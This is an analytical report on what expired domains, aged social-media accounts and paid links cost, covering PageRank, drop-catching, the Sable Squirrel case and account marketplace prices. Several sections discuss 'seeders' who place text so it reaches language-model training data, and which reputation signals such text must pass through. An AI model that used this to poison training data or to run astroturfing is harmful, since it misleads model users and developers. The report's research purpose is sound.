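# The Price of Borrowed Reputation in Markets for Expired Domains, Aged Accounts and Paid Links

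## What it means to buy a reputation

Domain names, user accounts and links from established websites tend to gain standing as they age, and people buy and sell all of them. A buyer can take over a web address that a charity used for fifteen years or a forum account with a long, friendly posting history, or pay for a link on someone else's well-regarded page. Both honest businesses and criminals buy in these markets. The markets also bear on the newer question of how much it would cost to place text where it will end up in the training data of language models.

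The domain samefacts.com hosted a policy blog for years and now carries illegal sports streams. *Sable Squirrel spends millions on expired domains*, an investigation by the network-security company Infoblox, describes it as one of many expired domains that a piracy and gambling operation bought for their history.

The operation got control over what appears at the blog's address, but not the blog's writers or their expertise. Strictly speaking, that control is all a domain gives its holder. The value comes from what other people left pointing there. *Used domain names are valuable*, published by SIDN, the registry for Dutch .nl names, mentions links from other sites, a good standing with search engines, visitors' bookmarks and mail systems that trust the domain. Things like these build up while a site is live and remain after it closes, because removing them would take many small edits by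 people who have no reason to make them.

### Borrowed reputation and its neighbours

Borrowed reputation is standing that one party earned and another uses after buying or renting the name, account or page that carries it. Earned reputation benefits the party that did the work. The streaming site, for example, borrows the reputation that the policy blog earned at the same address.

A forged reputation is one that nobody earned. For example, a seller might point thousands of junk links at an empty domain to raise its popularity score. The streaming sites that Infoblox examined display a "protected" badge from a copyright service, although the badge's own status page shows that the service never verified the operator's account or the domain. Forgery matters to buyers of borrowed reputation because a forged history can look much like a real one from the outside.

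Impersonation differs from buying a reputation. Someone who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address is pretending to hold a name that the bank still holds, whereas the buyer of an expired domain really does hold the name. But a buyer can also impersonate the former owner. SIDN warns that the new holder of a domain may receive mail meant for the old one, and may be able to reset the passwords of the old owner's accounts. A buyer who does that is acting as the former owner, which goes beyond borrowing a reputation. Theft is different too, because the thief uses another party's standing without paying for it. Infoblox found a sports-score app on Google Play under a developer account whose details belonged to a marriage and family therapy business, and concluded that someone had almost certainly hijacked the account.

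Borrowing a reputation is not necessarily dishonest. SIDN describes re-registering dropped names as a legitimate activity, usually with an honest motive. For example, a firm in the same line of business may want the name, or a start-up may want the extra visitors.

### How links came to count as votes

Much of what these buyers pay for is links, which can carry standing from one site to another. The words on a page are a poor guide to its importance, since its owner can repeat them at will. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a paper by Google's founders and two colleagues, proposed rating pages by the links between them. People mostly link to pages they think worth visiting, so a link works a bit like a vote. A link from a page with a high score counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them.

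Each score depends on other scores, so the calculation starts with a guess and repeats until the scores stop changing. Suppose there are three sites of one page each. A newspaper links to a blog, the blog links to the newspaper and to a shop, and the shop links to the newspaper. Each starts with a third of the total score. In every round, each page passes its whole score in equal parts to the pages it links to.

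| Round | Newspaper | Blog | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Eventually | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

In the last line, each page receives as much as it passes on. The blog gets 0.4 from the newspaper and passes on 0.2 through each of its two links, and the newspaper gets 0.2 from the blog and 0.2 from the shop. Each page's score is also the share of time that a person clicking links at random would spend on it. The full method lets this random surfer jump to any page, commonly 15% of the time, so that no page scores zero. With the jumps included, the newspaper scores 0.397, the blog 0.388 and the shop 0.215.

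Now suppose the blog closes, its domain lapses, and the shop's owner buys it. The newspaper's link still points to the blog's old address. The new owner deletes the blog's link to the newspaper and keeps the one to the shop. The three pages now form a ring, and their scores settle at a third each. The shop's score has risen from 0.215 to 0.333, although no outsider has changed a link.

The shop's owner could instead have let the blogger keep the domain and paid for the link, in effect renting a mention on it. A domain's owner decides everything that appears under the name for as long as the registration lasts, but the buyer of a paid link depends on the host. If the blogger takes the link down, the shop's PageRank falls to 0.05, its share of the random jumps. The blogger can also sell more links, and in the PageRank formula each new link on the page reduces what every earlier customer receives.

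Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has changed a lot since its launch and is still part of its core search engine. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports, from the judge's memorandum, that PageRank is one element in a larger quality score. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit in the antitrust litigation against Google, contains notes of an engineer describing PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source. According to the notes, it feeds a quality score that is "largely related to the site rather than the query". If such a score outlasts a change of owner, the buyer can use it for almost any subject.

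Buyers can't look up Google's internal scores, so they rely on other companies' estimates when deciding how much to pay. The best known is Domain Authority, from the software company Moz. According to DreamHost's *What is Domain Authority?*, Moz feeds data about a site's incoming links into a machine-learning model, which predicts on a scale from 1 to 100 how well the site is likely to rank against competitors. A high score reflects strong links and doesn't directly measure the quality of the content. Ahrefs, Semrush and Majestic offer similar scores. Kristi Hines, in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, concluded that none of these scores affects Google's rankings.

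### Crawls, pipelines and seeders

A training crawl, like a search engine, collects web pages automatically and in bulk. Developers take text from these pages to train language models. The crawling program starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page and adds the links it finds there to the list. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes the best-known open collection, with billions of pages in a typical release. No crawler can fetch the whole web, so it needs a rule for what to fetch first, which can be based on the pattern of links between sites.

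Most of what a web crawl collects is poor material, such as menus, adverts, duplicates and spam. A curation pipeline turns it into training text. It typically strips each page down to its main text, sorts pages by language, removes sites on a blocklist, filters for quality and removes repeated passages. Some of these steps depend on where a page came from, but an old and respected domain gives a page no advantage at the steps that depend only on its words.

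A seeder is someone who publishes text on the web so that it will enter training data and influence future models. A company might want models to describe its product favourably, or a government might want them to repeat its account of a war. Other buyers of borrowed reputation mostly want human visitors, directly or through a search engine, but a seeder only needs the text to get through the crawl and the pipeline.

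### Why names change hands

Economists have studied the sale of reputations more generally, looking at firms rather than websites. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, define a seller's reputation as the information and beliefs that buyers have about the seller's skill and behaviour. On this definition, a seller cannot hand over the reputation itself, because it exists in buyers' minds, but can hand over the name those buyers recognise.

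*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. Some owners are good at the work and some are bad, and clients can judge them only by the name's record. When clients cannot see a change of owner, there is always an active market in names. A retiring owner can sell the name because the buyer can charge what clients would have paid the seller.

Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names, so clients can't go on trusting a name through any number of sales. Suppose, for example, that clients pay 10 a year to a firm with a good name and 6 to an unknown one, and that owners work for two years. A good owner who starts from nothing earns 6 in the first year, does well, and earns 10 in the second, for a total of 16. Buying a good name would bring in 20, a gain of 4. A bad owner who starts from nothing earns 6, does badly, and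 then earns perhaps 2, for a total of 8. If clients believed that only good owners hold good names, they would put a failure down to bad luck and keep paying, so a bad owner with a good name would also earn 20, a gain of 12. The bad owner would therefore outbid the good one, and the clients' belief would be false. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad new owners have more need to buy a reputation because, unlike good ones, they can't build one unaided.

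*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, a later paper from the same line of work, finds that such a market also has a benefit, because owners who want a good price for the name keep making an effort until they retire. It also finds that the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) finds that trade in names can lower what good sellers earn from their reputations while they are still working. With dropped domains, the problem of bad buyers remains but the incentive to keep making an effort mostly disappears, because whoever let the name lapse has usually given up any claim on the price, and the money goes to the business that caught or auctioned it.

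Hakenes and Peitz argue that a reputation can sometimes be sold openly. Their example is the German doctor's practice. Patients can hardly miss that a new doctor has arrived, yet practices with many privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, sell at a premium. A good doctor keeps those patients, while a bad one loses many of them after the first treatments, so the good doctor will pay more for the practice. It is therefore sensible for patients to stay, although a guidebook for doctors that Hakenes and Peitz cite says that 30% of the privately insured leave on average. This works because the buyer goes on doing the seller's job and the patients soon find out how well. A streaming operation that takes over a policy blog doesn't continue the blog's work. Readers who came for policy gain nothing by staying, so any value left in the old name must come from people or programs that haven't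 detected the change.

### Why newcomers start at a disadvantage

Tadelis's model explains why someone would sell a good name. It explains less about why a new name is such a handicap, particularly online, where new names are often free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; published in a journal in 2001) argues that the handicap exists because new names are free.

In one model, members of a large community meet in random pairs and can see the full history of every name. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When members have to keep their names, cooperation holds up well because others can punish a cheat at the next meeting. When new names are free, a cheat can gain 2, drop the name and return the next day as a stranger, so cheating is profitable if the community cooperates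 with strangers.

The remedy is to treat newcomers worse than established members. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers have to cooperate while established members are allowed to take advantage of them some of the time, just often enough that starting again under a new name isn't worth it. In their examples from the early web, eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and *Magic* card traders without a record had to send a card first and hope the other trader kept the deal.

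Distrusting newcomers is unfair to the honest ones, and it wastes some value, since a meeting between a cheat and a cooperator produces 1 in total, while a meeting between two cooperators produces 2. Friedman and Resnick calculated that if a fraction α of members leaves and is replaced each period, the average payoff per period is about 1 − α/(2 − α), against 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the average is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. They also proved that when people can change names freely, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes.

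Charging for new names would deter cheats without any need to distrust newcomers. But a fee high enough to discourage rich cheats would shut out poor members, and even the best compromise may well fail to stop the richest from cheating.

Nobody in this model can buy a used name. If they could, a newcomer would pay for an established account to skip the dues, though not much more than the dues are worth, since waiting is always possible. A cheat could also buy one and return as an apparent veteran. The market price of a used account would then replace the dues as the deterrent to cheating. That price would work like the entry fee and would be just as weak a deterrent to anyone with money.

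### The two conditions for a positive price

Together, these models suggest that a second-hand reputation is worth paying for under two conditions. First, some reader must reward the history, or it is worthless to everyone. A "reader" here is any person or program that makes decisions based on a name, such as a search engine, a forum moderator, a mail filter or a curation pipeline. Second, that reader must not detect the sale, or must not act on it. Otherwise, the history is worth something only to a buyer who will carry on roughly as the seller did, like the good doctor.

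Both conditions apply to each reader separately. A visitor to samefacts.com can see at once that the blog has gone, but a link to it in a ten-year-old article stays until somebody edits the article. The market price combines what all these readers are worth to the highest bidders, while a seeder needs only a few of them. A domain might therefore be expensive because a search engine ranks it highly, yet be useless to a seeder if the pipeline ignores domains. Another might be cheap because a search engine detected the sale and cancelled the domain's old standing, yet still get credit from a crawl that relies on old links.

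## Dropped domains and what they cost

The holder of a domain name registers it for one to ten years and has to keep renewing it. When the payments stop, the name goes through several waiting periods before someone else can register it. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) describes these stages for the generic top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .org that don't belong to a country. Registries and registrars run the process. A registry, such as Verisign for .com, keeps the master list of names under an ending, and registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell registrations to the public.

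### From expiry to release

Suppose a charity forgets to renew a .com name that expires on 1 March. The registry automatically renews the name for a year and gives the registrar 45 days to cancel the renewal without paying for it. During this grace period the registrar usually switches off the charity's site or puts up a notice, and the charity can still renew, in some cases for a late fee. If the charity does nothing, the registrar normally deletes the registration just before the 45 days run out, in mid-April. For the next 30 days, called the redemption period, the name doesn't work and only the charity can get it back, at a higher price. In mid-May the name enters a final five-day stage called pending delete, after which the registry releases it for anyone to register.

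Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, a guide from the company that runs .uk, gives the same periods of 45, 30 and 5 days for generic domains. In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues examined millions of names that dropped in 2017 and found a large peak at 445 days after creation, which is one year plus the 80 days these periods add up to. Country registries set their own rules, and according to Infoblox some allow a shorter recovery period or none.

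### Auctions before deletion

Many expired names are sold before they are deleted. The registrar still controls the name during the 45-day grace period and can auction it. In 2017, GoDaddy began charging a late fee on the 19th day after expiry and opened an auction on the 26th. The old owner could still renew. Otherwise, the registrar replaced the old owner's details with the winning bidder's, and the registration continued. Registrars take almost no risk in these sales because they can delete an unsold name before the registry's fee is due.

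A name sold in this way keeps its original creation date. Anyone who looks it up sees an unbroken registration dating from, say, 2009, although other records may reveal the sale. Some spam defences examine a domain only when somebody registers it, and Lauinger and colleagues point out that these defences miss such sales because no new registration takes place.

### The race for deleted names

A deleted domain name gets a new creation date even if someone re-registers it within a second. In *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly deleted .com names were re-registered over eight weeks in early 2018. Verisign released between 66,000 and 112,000 names each day, over about an hour starting at 2 pm Eastern Time. It released them in a fixed order, which the researchers reconstructed from the time each registration was last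 updated. New owners registered 9.5% of the names with a delay of zero seconds, and only 13% had been taken after 24 hours. Old names made up an unusually large share of the zero-second registrations.

Nobody can compete at this speed by hand. A customer who wants a particular name places a backorder with a drop-catching service, which floods the registry with requests around the time it expects the name to be released. Registries limit how many requests each registrar can make, so the big services run many registrars. In the 2017 study, three of them controlled 75% of all accredited registrars. Most requests fail, and some of these registrars succeeded only once in 2,000 attempts. When a service catches a name that several customers ordered, it typically holds a three-day private auction among them.

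Backorders cost two to ten times as much as an ordinary registration. A buyer who waits can pay the ordinary price for any name the backorder services leave unregistered.

### How many names come back

Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic top-level domains in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 18 million a year. They made up nearly 20% of all new registrations under those domains, with shares of 24.5% for .com and close to 30% for .net and .xyz. With the country-code domains that Infoblox could observe, the total was around 65,000 a day. For scale, Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) reports 401.6 million registered names worldwide.

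Infoblox keeps a record of every domain it has seen, and it counts a re-registration when a known name appears with a new creation date. This method misses names that registrars auction before deletion, because their creation dates don't change, and names under country registries that don't publish creation dates. The full trade in used names is therefore larger than 65,000 a day. GoDaddy (2026) reports that it adds more than 50,000 expired names to its auctions every day, though most names in such auctions never get a bid.

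These figures do not represent 50,400 purchases of reputation. Criminals register names in bulk and abandon them, so many dropped domains have no good history to borrow. Some of the new owners may not know that the name was registered before. Infoblox tried to find out how many of the names went to people who meant to use them and how many went to investors, but concluded that it couldn't tell from public records.

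### Which names find a buyer

The best evidence on what buyers look for dates from 2017, when Miramirkhani and colleagues followed 28 million expiring .com, .net and .org names for nine months. Buyers caught about 10% of them, mostly on the day of release. To see how these differed from the rest, the researchers compared 98,817 names caught immediately with 873,854 still unregistered two months later, using ten randomly chosen daily lists.

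| | Caught immediately | Still free after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 49 months | 32 months |
| Average length | 10 characters | 12 characters |
| Contains a hyphen | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Has pages in the Internet Archive | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Among the million most visited sites | 3.3% | 0.6% |

Buyers clearly favoured names with a history. But almost nine in ten of the names they caught had no archived page, so most can't have had much of a website. Many of these buyers presumably wanted the name itself.

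In the same sample, about 10,700 of the caught names had archived pages, as did about 28,000 of the free ones. Buyers therefore took roughly 28% of the names with an archived past and 9% of those without one. The other 72% of names with a past were still available two months later for the ordinary fee, about $10 at the time, so a buyer who needed some history, and didn't mind whose, did not have to win an auction. However, an archived page shows only that a site once existed, and many of these sites may have had no links or visitors worth having.

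Professionals do most of the trade. Miramirkhani and colleagues grouped the new registrations by email address and found that drop-catching services held 60% of the names on the day of release, before passing many of them on. Investors with between 100 and 10,000 names held 27%. One registrant had spent at least $115,000 to catch more than 11,000 names in three months. A month after the catch, 69% of the names in a larger sample showed adverts or a parking page, and under 11% had real content. Operators of private blog networks also buy used names, but their sites need content, so they can only have been a small part of the market in 2017.

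### What used names sell for

Most second-hand domain names are cheap. *Analysis of Domain Name Sales and Auctions*, a Technical University of Munich study by Ge, Dietze and Sattler, covers 32.4 million names listed on five marketplaces from late December 2023 to November 2024. On GoDaddy, the largest of the five, an average of only 1.1% of the listed names sold each month. Across all five, about 73% of the names that sold probably went for less than $50, and about 83% for less than $100.

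The "probably" is there because the researchers downloaded the listings once a day and missed any later bids. If a name stood at $45 at the last download and sold for $80 that evening, they would have recorded $45. Bidders tend to come late, and many auctions received their last recorded bid in the final 10 to 20% of their running time. Every price in the study is therefore a lower bound, and the true shares under $50 and $100 must be somewhat smaller than 73% and 83%. Ge and colleagues also cut the highest 5% of prices from their chart. If they cut them from the percentages as well, the shares of all sales fall to at most 69% and 79%.

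Dynadot's *Q2 2026 Domain Intelligence Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern in more than 54,000 sales completed on the registrar's marketplace between April and June 2026, including expired names, backorders and names listed by their owners. The median price was $18.87, two cents more than a year earlier, and 88.9% of the names sold for under $50. Fewer than 1% of sales reached $1,000, but they brought in close to a third of the money. About seven sales in 10,000 went above $5,000.

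Names sell for far more when the owner can wait for the right buyer. SIDN's *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026) gives a median sale price of $800 and an average of about $2,750 on the marketplace Sedo in 2025, where the most expensive name, gx.com, sold for $1.2 million. The *Domain Investment Index* (2026), a quarterly report on sales through the payment service Escrow.com, gives a median of $4,750 for names sold without a website in the second quarter of 2026. People are more likely to pay for escrow on large sales, so that figure reflects the expensive end of the market. The $18.87 figure is a better starting point for estimating the price of a typical dropped domain.

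### The Sable Squirrel purchases

Sable Squirrel is Infoblox's name for the piracy and gambling operation that turned the policy blog samefacts.com into a streaming site. It is the best-documented case of a buyer acquiring domains in bulk for their history. The operation controls more than 10,000 domains. Some are cheap, disposable new registrations that resemble its own streaming brands, such as Xoilac and Socolive. The rest are expired domains that it buys at auction, mostly through GoDaddy, with DropCatch a clear second.

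Infoblox found prices for roughly 160 of the expired domains Sable Squirrel bought, which came to more than $430,000, an average of about $2,700. From these it estimated that Sable Squirrel had spent more than $7 million on expired domains altogether, the largest such budget it has attributed to one actor. The former owners include press outlets, charities, a French football club and a Brazilian community bank.

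Sable Squirrel appears to have begun buying domains in June 2023, and it made about 12% of its purchases in May 2026, just before the football World Cup. The median time from purchase to use was about five days. Nearly a quarter of the domains went live on the day they were bought, and 94% did so within two weeks. Infoblox attributes this speed to the inherited reputation and traffic, which lose value while a domain sits idle.

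Several accounts of the case have misreported what the $7 million bought. Tarre (2026), in *Cyber criminals spend USD $7 million on expired domains*, reported that it had bought more than 10,000 expired domains, and ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* repeated the claim. The 10,000 include the cheap new lookalikes, while the $7 million covers only the expired domains, so dividing one by the other, which gives about $700 per domain, does not produce a meaningful price. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* kept the two figures apart and made clear that the $7 million was an extrapolation.

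At $2,700 each, $7 million would buy about 2,600 names, or roughly a quarter of the inventory. This estimate assumes that the 160 priced domains are typical of the rest, and they may not be. Infoblox could price only the sales it found, and a sale for thousands of dollars probably leaves more of a public trace than a sale for $30. If the other 2,440 names cost $500 each on average, the total would be about $1.65 million. A few very expensive purchases could also have raised the sample's average. The $430,000 total for the priced domains is solid, but the $7 million estimate could easily be several times too high.

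Even on the higher estimate, Sable Squirrel is a modest customer for this market. *How Much Does GoDaddy Make From These Expired Auctions* (2025), from a newsletter for domain investors, tracked GoDaddy's expired-name auctions throughout November 2025. Its daily figures add up to about $4.4 million, a little less than its printed total of $4,537,000. Sable Squirrel's $7 million over the three years since June 2023 is about $190,000 a month, which would be around 4% of November's auction money if it had all gone through GoDaddy.

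### Paying for the name and paying for its history

An auction price covers everything that comes with a domain, and buyers can want different parts of it. Dynadot's ten largest sales of the quarter include 4439.com for $9,911 and 5jl.com for $10,211, both from auctions of expired names. Such short names are scarce, and an investor might pay the same for one that had never carried a website. Sable Squirrel, by contrast, bought krogeralbertsons.com, which was created for a planned merger between two American supermarket chains. The name is useless to a Vietnamese football site, so the operation must have paid for what the domain had gained from its earlier use.

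Traders know the second sort of sale well. In *Unstoppable Domains*, a thread on a domain investors' forum, one participant complained that people kept seeing long, awkward names sell for high prices and concluding that such names were in fashion. The participant wrote that most of these names had belonged to failed businesses, and that the buyers wanted the sites' traffic and links. GoDaddy caters to the same demand. In May 2026 it added link data and Semrush's authority score to its auction listings, so that bidders no longer had to look them up elsewhere. It told customers that a domain with high authority and good links "is worth more than one without". GoDaddy has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and it gave no sales figures to support the claim.

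Dynadot does have sales figures, and at first sight they contradict GoDaddy. The median price of names with 10,000 incoming links was only 5% higher than that of names with 50. Names with no links sold for about 10% below the market median. Names that sold for more than $5,000 had a median of 14 links, compared with 18 for the whole market, and were no older than average. These expensive names were short, and other people had already registered the same name under a median of 26 other endings, compared with two for the whole market.

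These figures are the closest available measure of how much links add to the price, but they are a poor one. The median price was exactly $18.87 for names of every length, for names containing an AI keyword, and for names of every age from one year to twenty. Such different groups would be unlikely to share a median to the cent unless a great many names sold at one standard minimum price, presumably to the only person who wanted them. The median would therefore stay at $18.87 even if 20% of the heavily linked names sold for $3,000 each and the rest for $18.87.

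The link counts are also flawed because they treat all links alike. Ten thousand links from the footer of one spam site count for far more than fifty from universities and newspapers, though a search engine would probably give the fifty more weight. The sales above $5,000 cover about forty names, most of which sold at a fixed price. If Sable Squirrel's average is any guide, bidders who pay for history do much of their buying between $1,000 and $5,000, and Dynadot doesn't give link figures for that range.

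A better test would compare the auction prices of names that are alike in length, wording and ending but differ in the quality of their links. GoDaddy now offers daily files of its listings that include link data, so someone with access to the closing prices could run this test.

Until then, Sable Squirrel's own spending allows a rough comparison. The operation registers thousands of new lookalike domains at the ordinary fee, but for similar streaming sites it also pays an average of perhaps $2,700 for an expired domain with a history. It has done this for three years, so it presumably thinks the expired domains are worth the price. That puts the value of a well-chosen domain's history, to this buyer, in the low thousands of dollars. Because the winner of an auction only has to beat the runner-up, at least one other bidder must usually have been willing to pay nearly as much.

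That sum still covers links, visitors, age and a clean record with security filters. The old website itself seems to add little. In the Escrow.com figures, names sold with a site had a median price of $4,023, compared with $4,750 for bare names. The two groups contained different names, so the gap doesn't prove that a site lowers the price, but it gives no sign that buyers pay extra for the old pages.

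### Traffic without esteem

The purchase of veinteractive.com doesn't fit any of this very well. The domain belonged to Ve Interactive, a British advertising technology company that was once valued at over a billion dollars and collapsed in 2017. Thousands of other companies' websites still send requests to the domain every day, and Sable Squirrel now receives them.

Visitors' browsers make these requests automatically. A company that uses an outside advertising service typically pastes a line of code into its own pages, which makes each visitor's browser fetch something from the service's domain. If the service closes and nobody removes the line, browsers keep sending requests to the domain, and whoever registers it next can respond to them. Unlike the links that PageRank counts as votes, these requests don't mean that anyone has recommended veinteractive.com or decided to trust its new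 owner. Most of the companies concerned have probably forgotten that the code is there.

Such traffic can be valuable and dangerous even when the domain has no good reputation. Infoblox describes a domain that a marketing start-up had used to deliver files to its customers' pages. The domain lapsed after a larger company bought the start-up, but major media sites kept requesting files from it for years without getting a response. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

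Some buyers want traffic and don't care about reputation. The clearest sign is that they buy domains with terrible records. In the 2017 data, buyers caught domains that Google had flagged as malicious at twice the rate of other domains. In the third part of its investigation, Infoblox described groups that specialise in expired malicious domains. Hackers had planted references to these domains in other people's websites, and the references keep sending visitors after the original criminals let the names lapse. Tarre puts the number of compromised sites in the tens of thousands. One of the groups sells this traffic to advertising networks.

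A former owner's dependence on a name can push up the price in a similar way. Infoblox accidentally let one of its internal domains lapse, and the new holder asked for $40,000 to give it back. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen to more than $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox they had faced demands of over $100,000. These are only asking prices, but they would make little sense for a name with no public reputation unless the old owner's systems or staff still relied on it.

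All of this traffic is close to worthless to a seeder. The browsers that call veinteractive.com are requesting a piece of code, and they would keep requesting it no matter what text the new owner put on the front page. Their requests would not make a training crawl that follows links any more likely to find that text.

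## Aged accounts and what they cost

A social media or forum account, unlike a domain, exists on somebody else's site, where the platform can close the account and moderators can delete its posts. An account with a good record can be worth money partly because platforms and moderators are more willing to let it post.

### What an account's record vouches for

An account's age shows that it has existed for some time without the platform closing it. Anyone can register an account and wait, but nobody can speed this up. Followers will see the account's new posts, and other readers may take a large following as a sign of trust. A posting history lets a reader check whether someone recommending a face cream also posts about other things. A forum score totals other users' votes on the account's posts.

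Scores matter most on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. *Karma Chameleons* (Floam, 2025) defines Reddit's score, karma, as upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit displays karma on each profile, and subreddits can require a minimum before an account may post or comment, as *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. A new account has no karma, so it can't contribute to these subreddits, however good its contribution would be. The minimum works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. Some operators meet it for many accounts by "karma farming", posting recycled or agreeable material just to collect votes.

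Readers use posting histories to catch advertisers. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes an account that praised one company's acne spray in a skincare subreddit. Its profile showed similar praise in other threads and subreddits, and a moderator took action against it. On r/indieheads, a music subreddit, moderators found within a week four accounts that they believe belonged to record labels. The accounts had posted only about their own labels' artists.

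A varied history proves much less about an account than a suspicious one does. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh studied 51,129 comments in six subreddits about knives and looked up the full histories of the accounts that mentioned brands most heavily. These accounts were about four and a half years old and had posted across 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group. Their age and range of interests can't show whether they belonged to honest enthusiasts or to advertisers with well-kept accounts.

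### New, hacked and rented accounts

Aged accounts differ from other products that sellers often offer beside them, including bulk new accounts and hacked accounts. Bulk new accounts have no record. Sellers register them in large numbers, and customers use them for jobs such as adding followers or votes. A hacked account may have an excellent record, but its owner never agreed to sell it and may get it back. Buyers can't easily rule out that an account was hacked. Miguel and Grégoire, writing for the research group EU DisinfoLab, note that buyers usually don't know where an account came from, although it often still carries traces of its first owner.

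The owner of a rented account keeps control of it, and the customer pays to post through it. One rental service advertises Reddit accounts at least 30 days old, with at least 100 karma, for $79 a month.

### Asking prices on public marketplaces

*Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest survey of the trade. The researchers found 58 websites that trade in accounts and studied the 11 where at least some listings showed the account's name. Between February and June 2024, they collected 38,253 listings for accounts on five platforms. Of these, 11,457 linked to the account itself, so the researchers could look up its followers, posts and, often, its creation date. They also searched underground markets by hand but found only 65 relevant posts. Most of the visible trade takes place in the open, since selling an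 account breaks platforms' rules but is not in itself illegal.

The median asking price was $157. The paper's conclusion gives $120, but the summary of the October 2025 conference version still gives $157. Prices differed greatly between platforms.

| Platform | Listings | Median asking price | Median followers, according to sellers | Median followers, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,216 | $14 | 76,050 | 27,669 |
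| X | 3,319 | $17 | 3,077 | 2,752 |
| Instagram | 12,658 | $298 | 26,998 | 8,362 |
| TikTok | 8,973 | $755 | 20,807 | 1 |
| YouTube | 9,087 | $759 | 25,700 | 8,460 |

The two columns on followers cover different accounts. Sellers gave a number in 40% of listings, and the researchers could measure only the 30% that linked to an account, so the gaps between the columns don't prove that sellers exaggerate. A $14 Facebook account is more likely to be a bare profile whose seller had no following to advertise than an account with 76,050 followers. The TikTok median of one follower is very hard to reconcile with a $755 asking price, and may reflect a fault in the data or a batch of empty accounts.

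All of these are asking prices, and some are absurdly high. The listings add up to $64 million, but the 345 priced above $20,000, fewer than 1% of the listings, account for $38 million (59%) of that. Without them, the average asking price falls from about $1,680 to $690. The platform totals also don't match the $64 million figure. Beluri and colleagues give TikTok the highest total, at $12.8 million, and Facebook the lowest, at $146,000, so the five platforms together can't exceed about $51 million. The medians are a better guide because a few extreme prices barely move them.

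In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) followed one of the same marketplaces from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 1,590 completed sales with a disclosed price. The average sale price was about $730, while the average asking price was $5,400. Cheap accounts probably make up a larger share of the disclosed sales than of the listings, so the gap doesn't mean that sellers typically accept a seventh of what they ask. It is still a good reason to treat asking prices as upper limits.

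### Audience more than age

Most accounts in these markets are not very old. In the 2024 survey, over 70% of those with known creation dates were less than three and a half years old. Cuevas and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,024 YouTube channels that changed identity after their owners listed them for sale. The oldest video on these channels was 20 months old on average, compared with 132 months in a random sample of channels with more than 1,000 subscribers. Deleting early videos makes a channel look younger, which may explain part of the gap.

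Sellers mostly offer an audience. In some categories, they ask well over $16.52 per thousand followers, the price an earlier study found for artificial ones, so an audience that looks real seems to fetch more than a fake one. A few accounts also bring in money. Beluri and colleagues found 164 listings that stated a monthly income, with a median of $136, and the buyer of such an account is paying partly for that income.

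The audience is worth buying only if it stays after the sale. After changing identity, 53% of the 1,024 YouTube channels went on to carry political, financial or other types of content that YouTube regulates closely. The 1,024 channels still gained subscribers on average, so most followers apparently didn't notice or didn't mind.

In Paraguay in 2022, more than 22,000 people who had followed an account for news of vaccination sites found themselves following a branch of the ruling party instead. Someone had allegedly sold the account. Users complained, the press covered the story, and the owners removed the account within days.

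A seeder has little use for followers, so the Instagram and YouTube prices are a poor guide to what a seeder would have to pay. The price of age and good standing alone would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing what an account with neither costs.

### What a new account costs

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account. Vendors with banks of SIM cards, or with virtual numbers, sell the use of a number for that one message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what these vendors charge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the accompanying paper in *Science*, puts the index's coverage at more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

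In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn. Telegram cost 89 cents and WhatsApp $1.02. The average across all platforms also varied with the country of the phone number. It was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK and 26 cents in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

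Making an account takes more than a verification, and the verification may fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, each success at the 21% rate would cost about $1.24. A person or program must then fill in the profile. Even so, the minimum cost of making an account is somewhere around a dollar or less in most countries.

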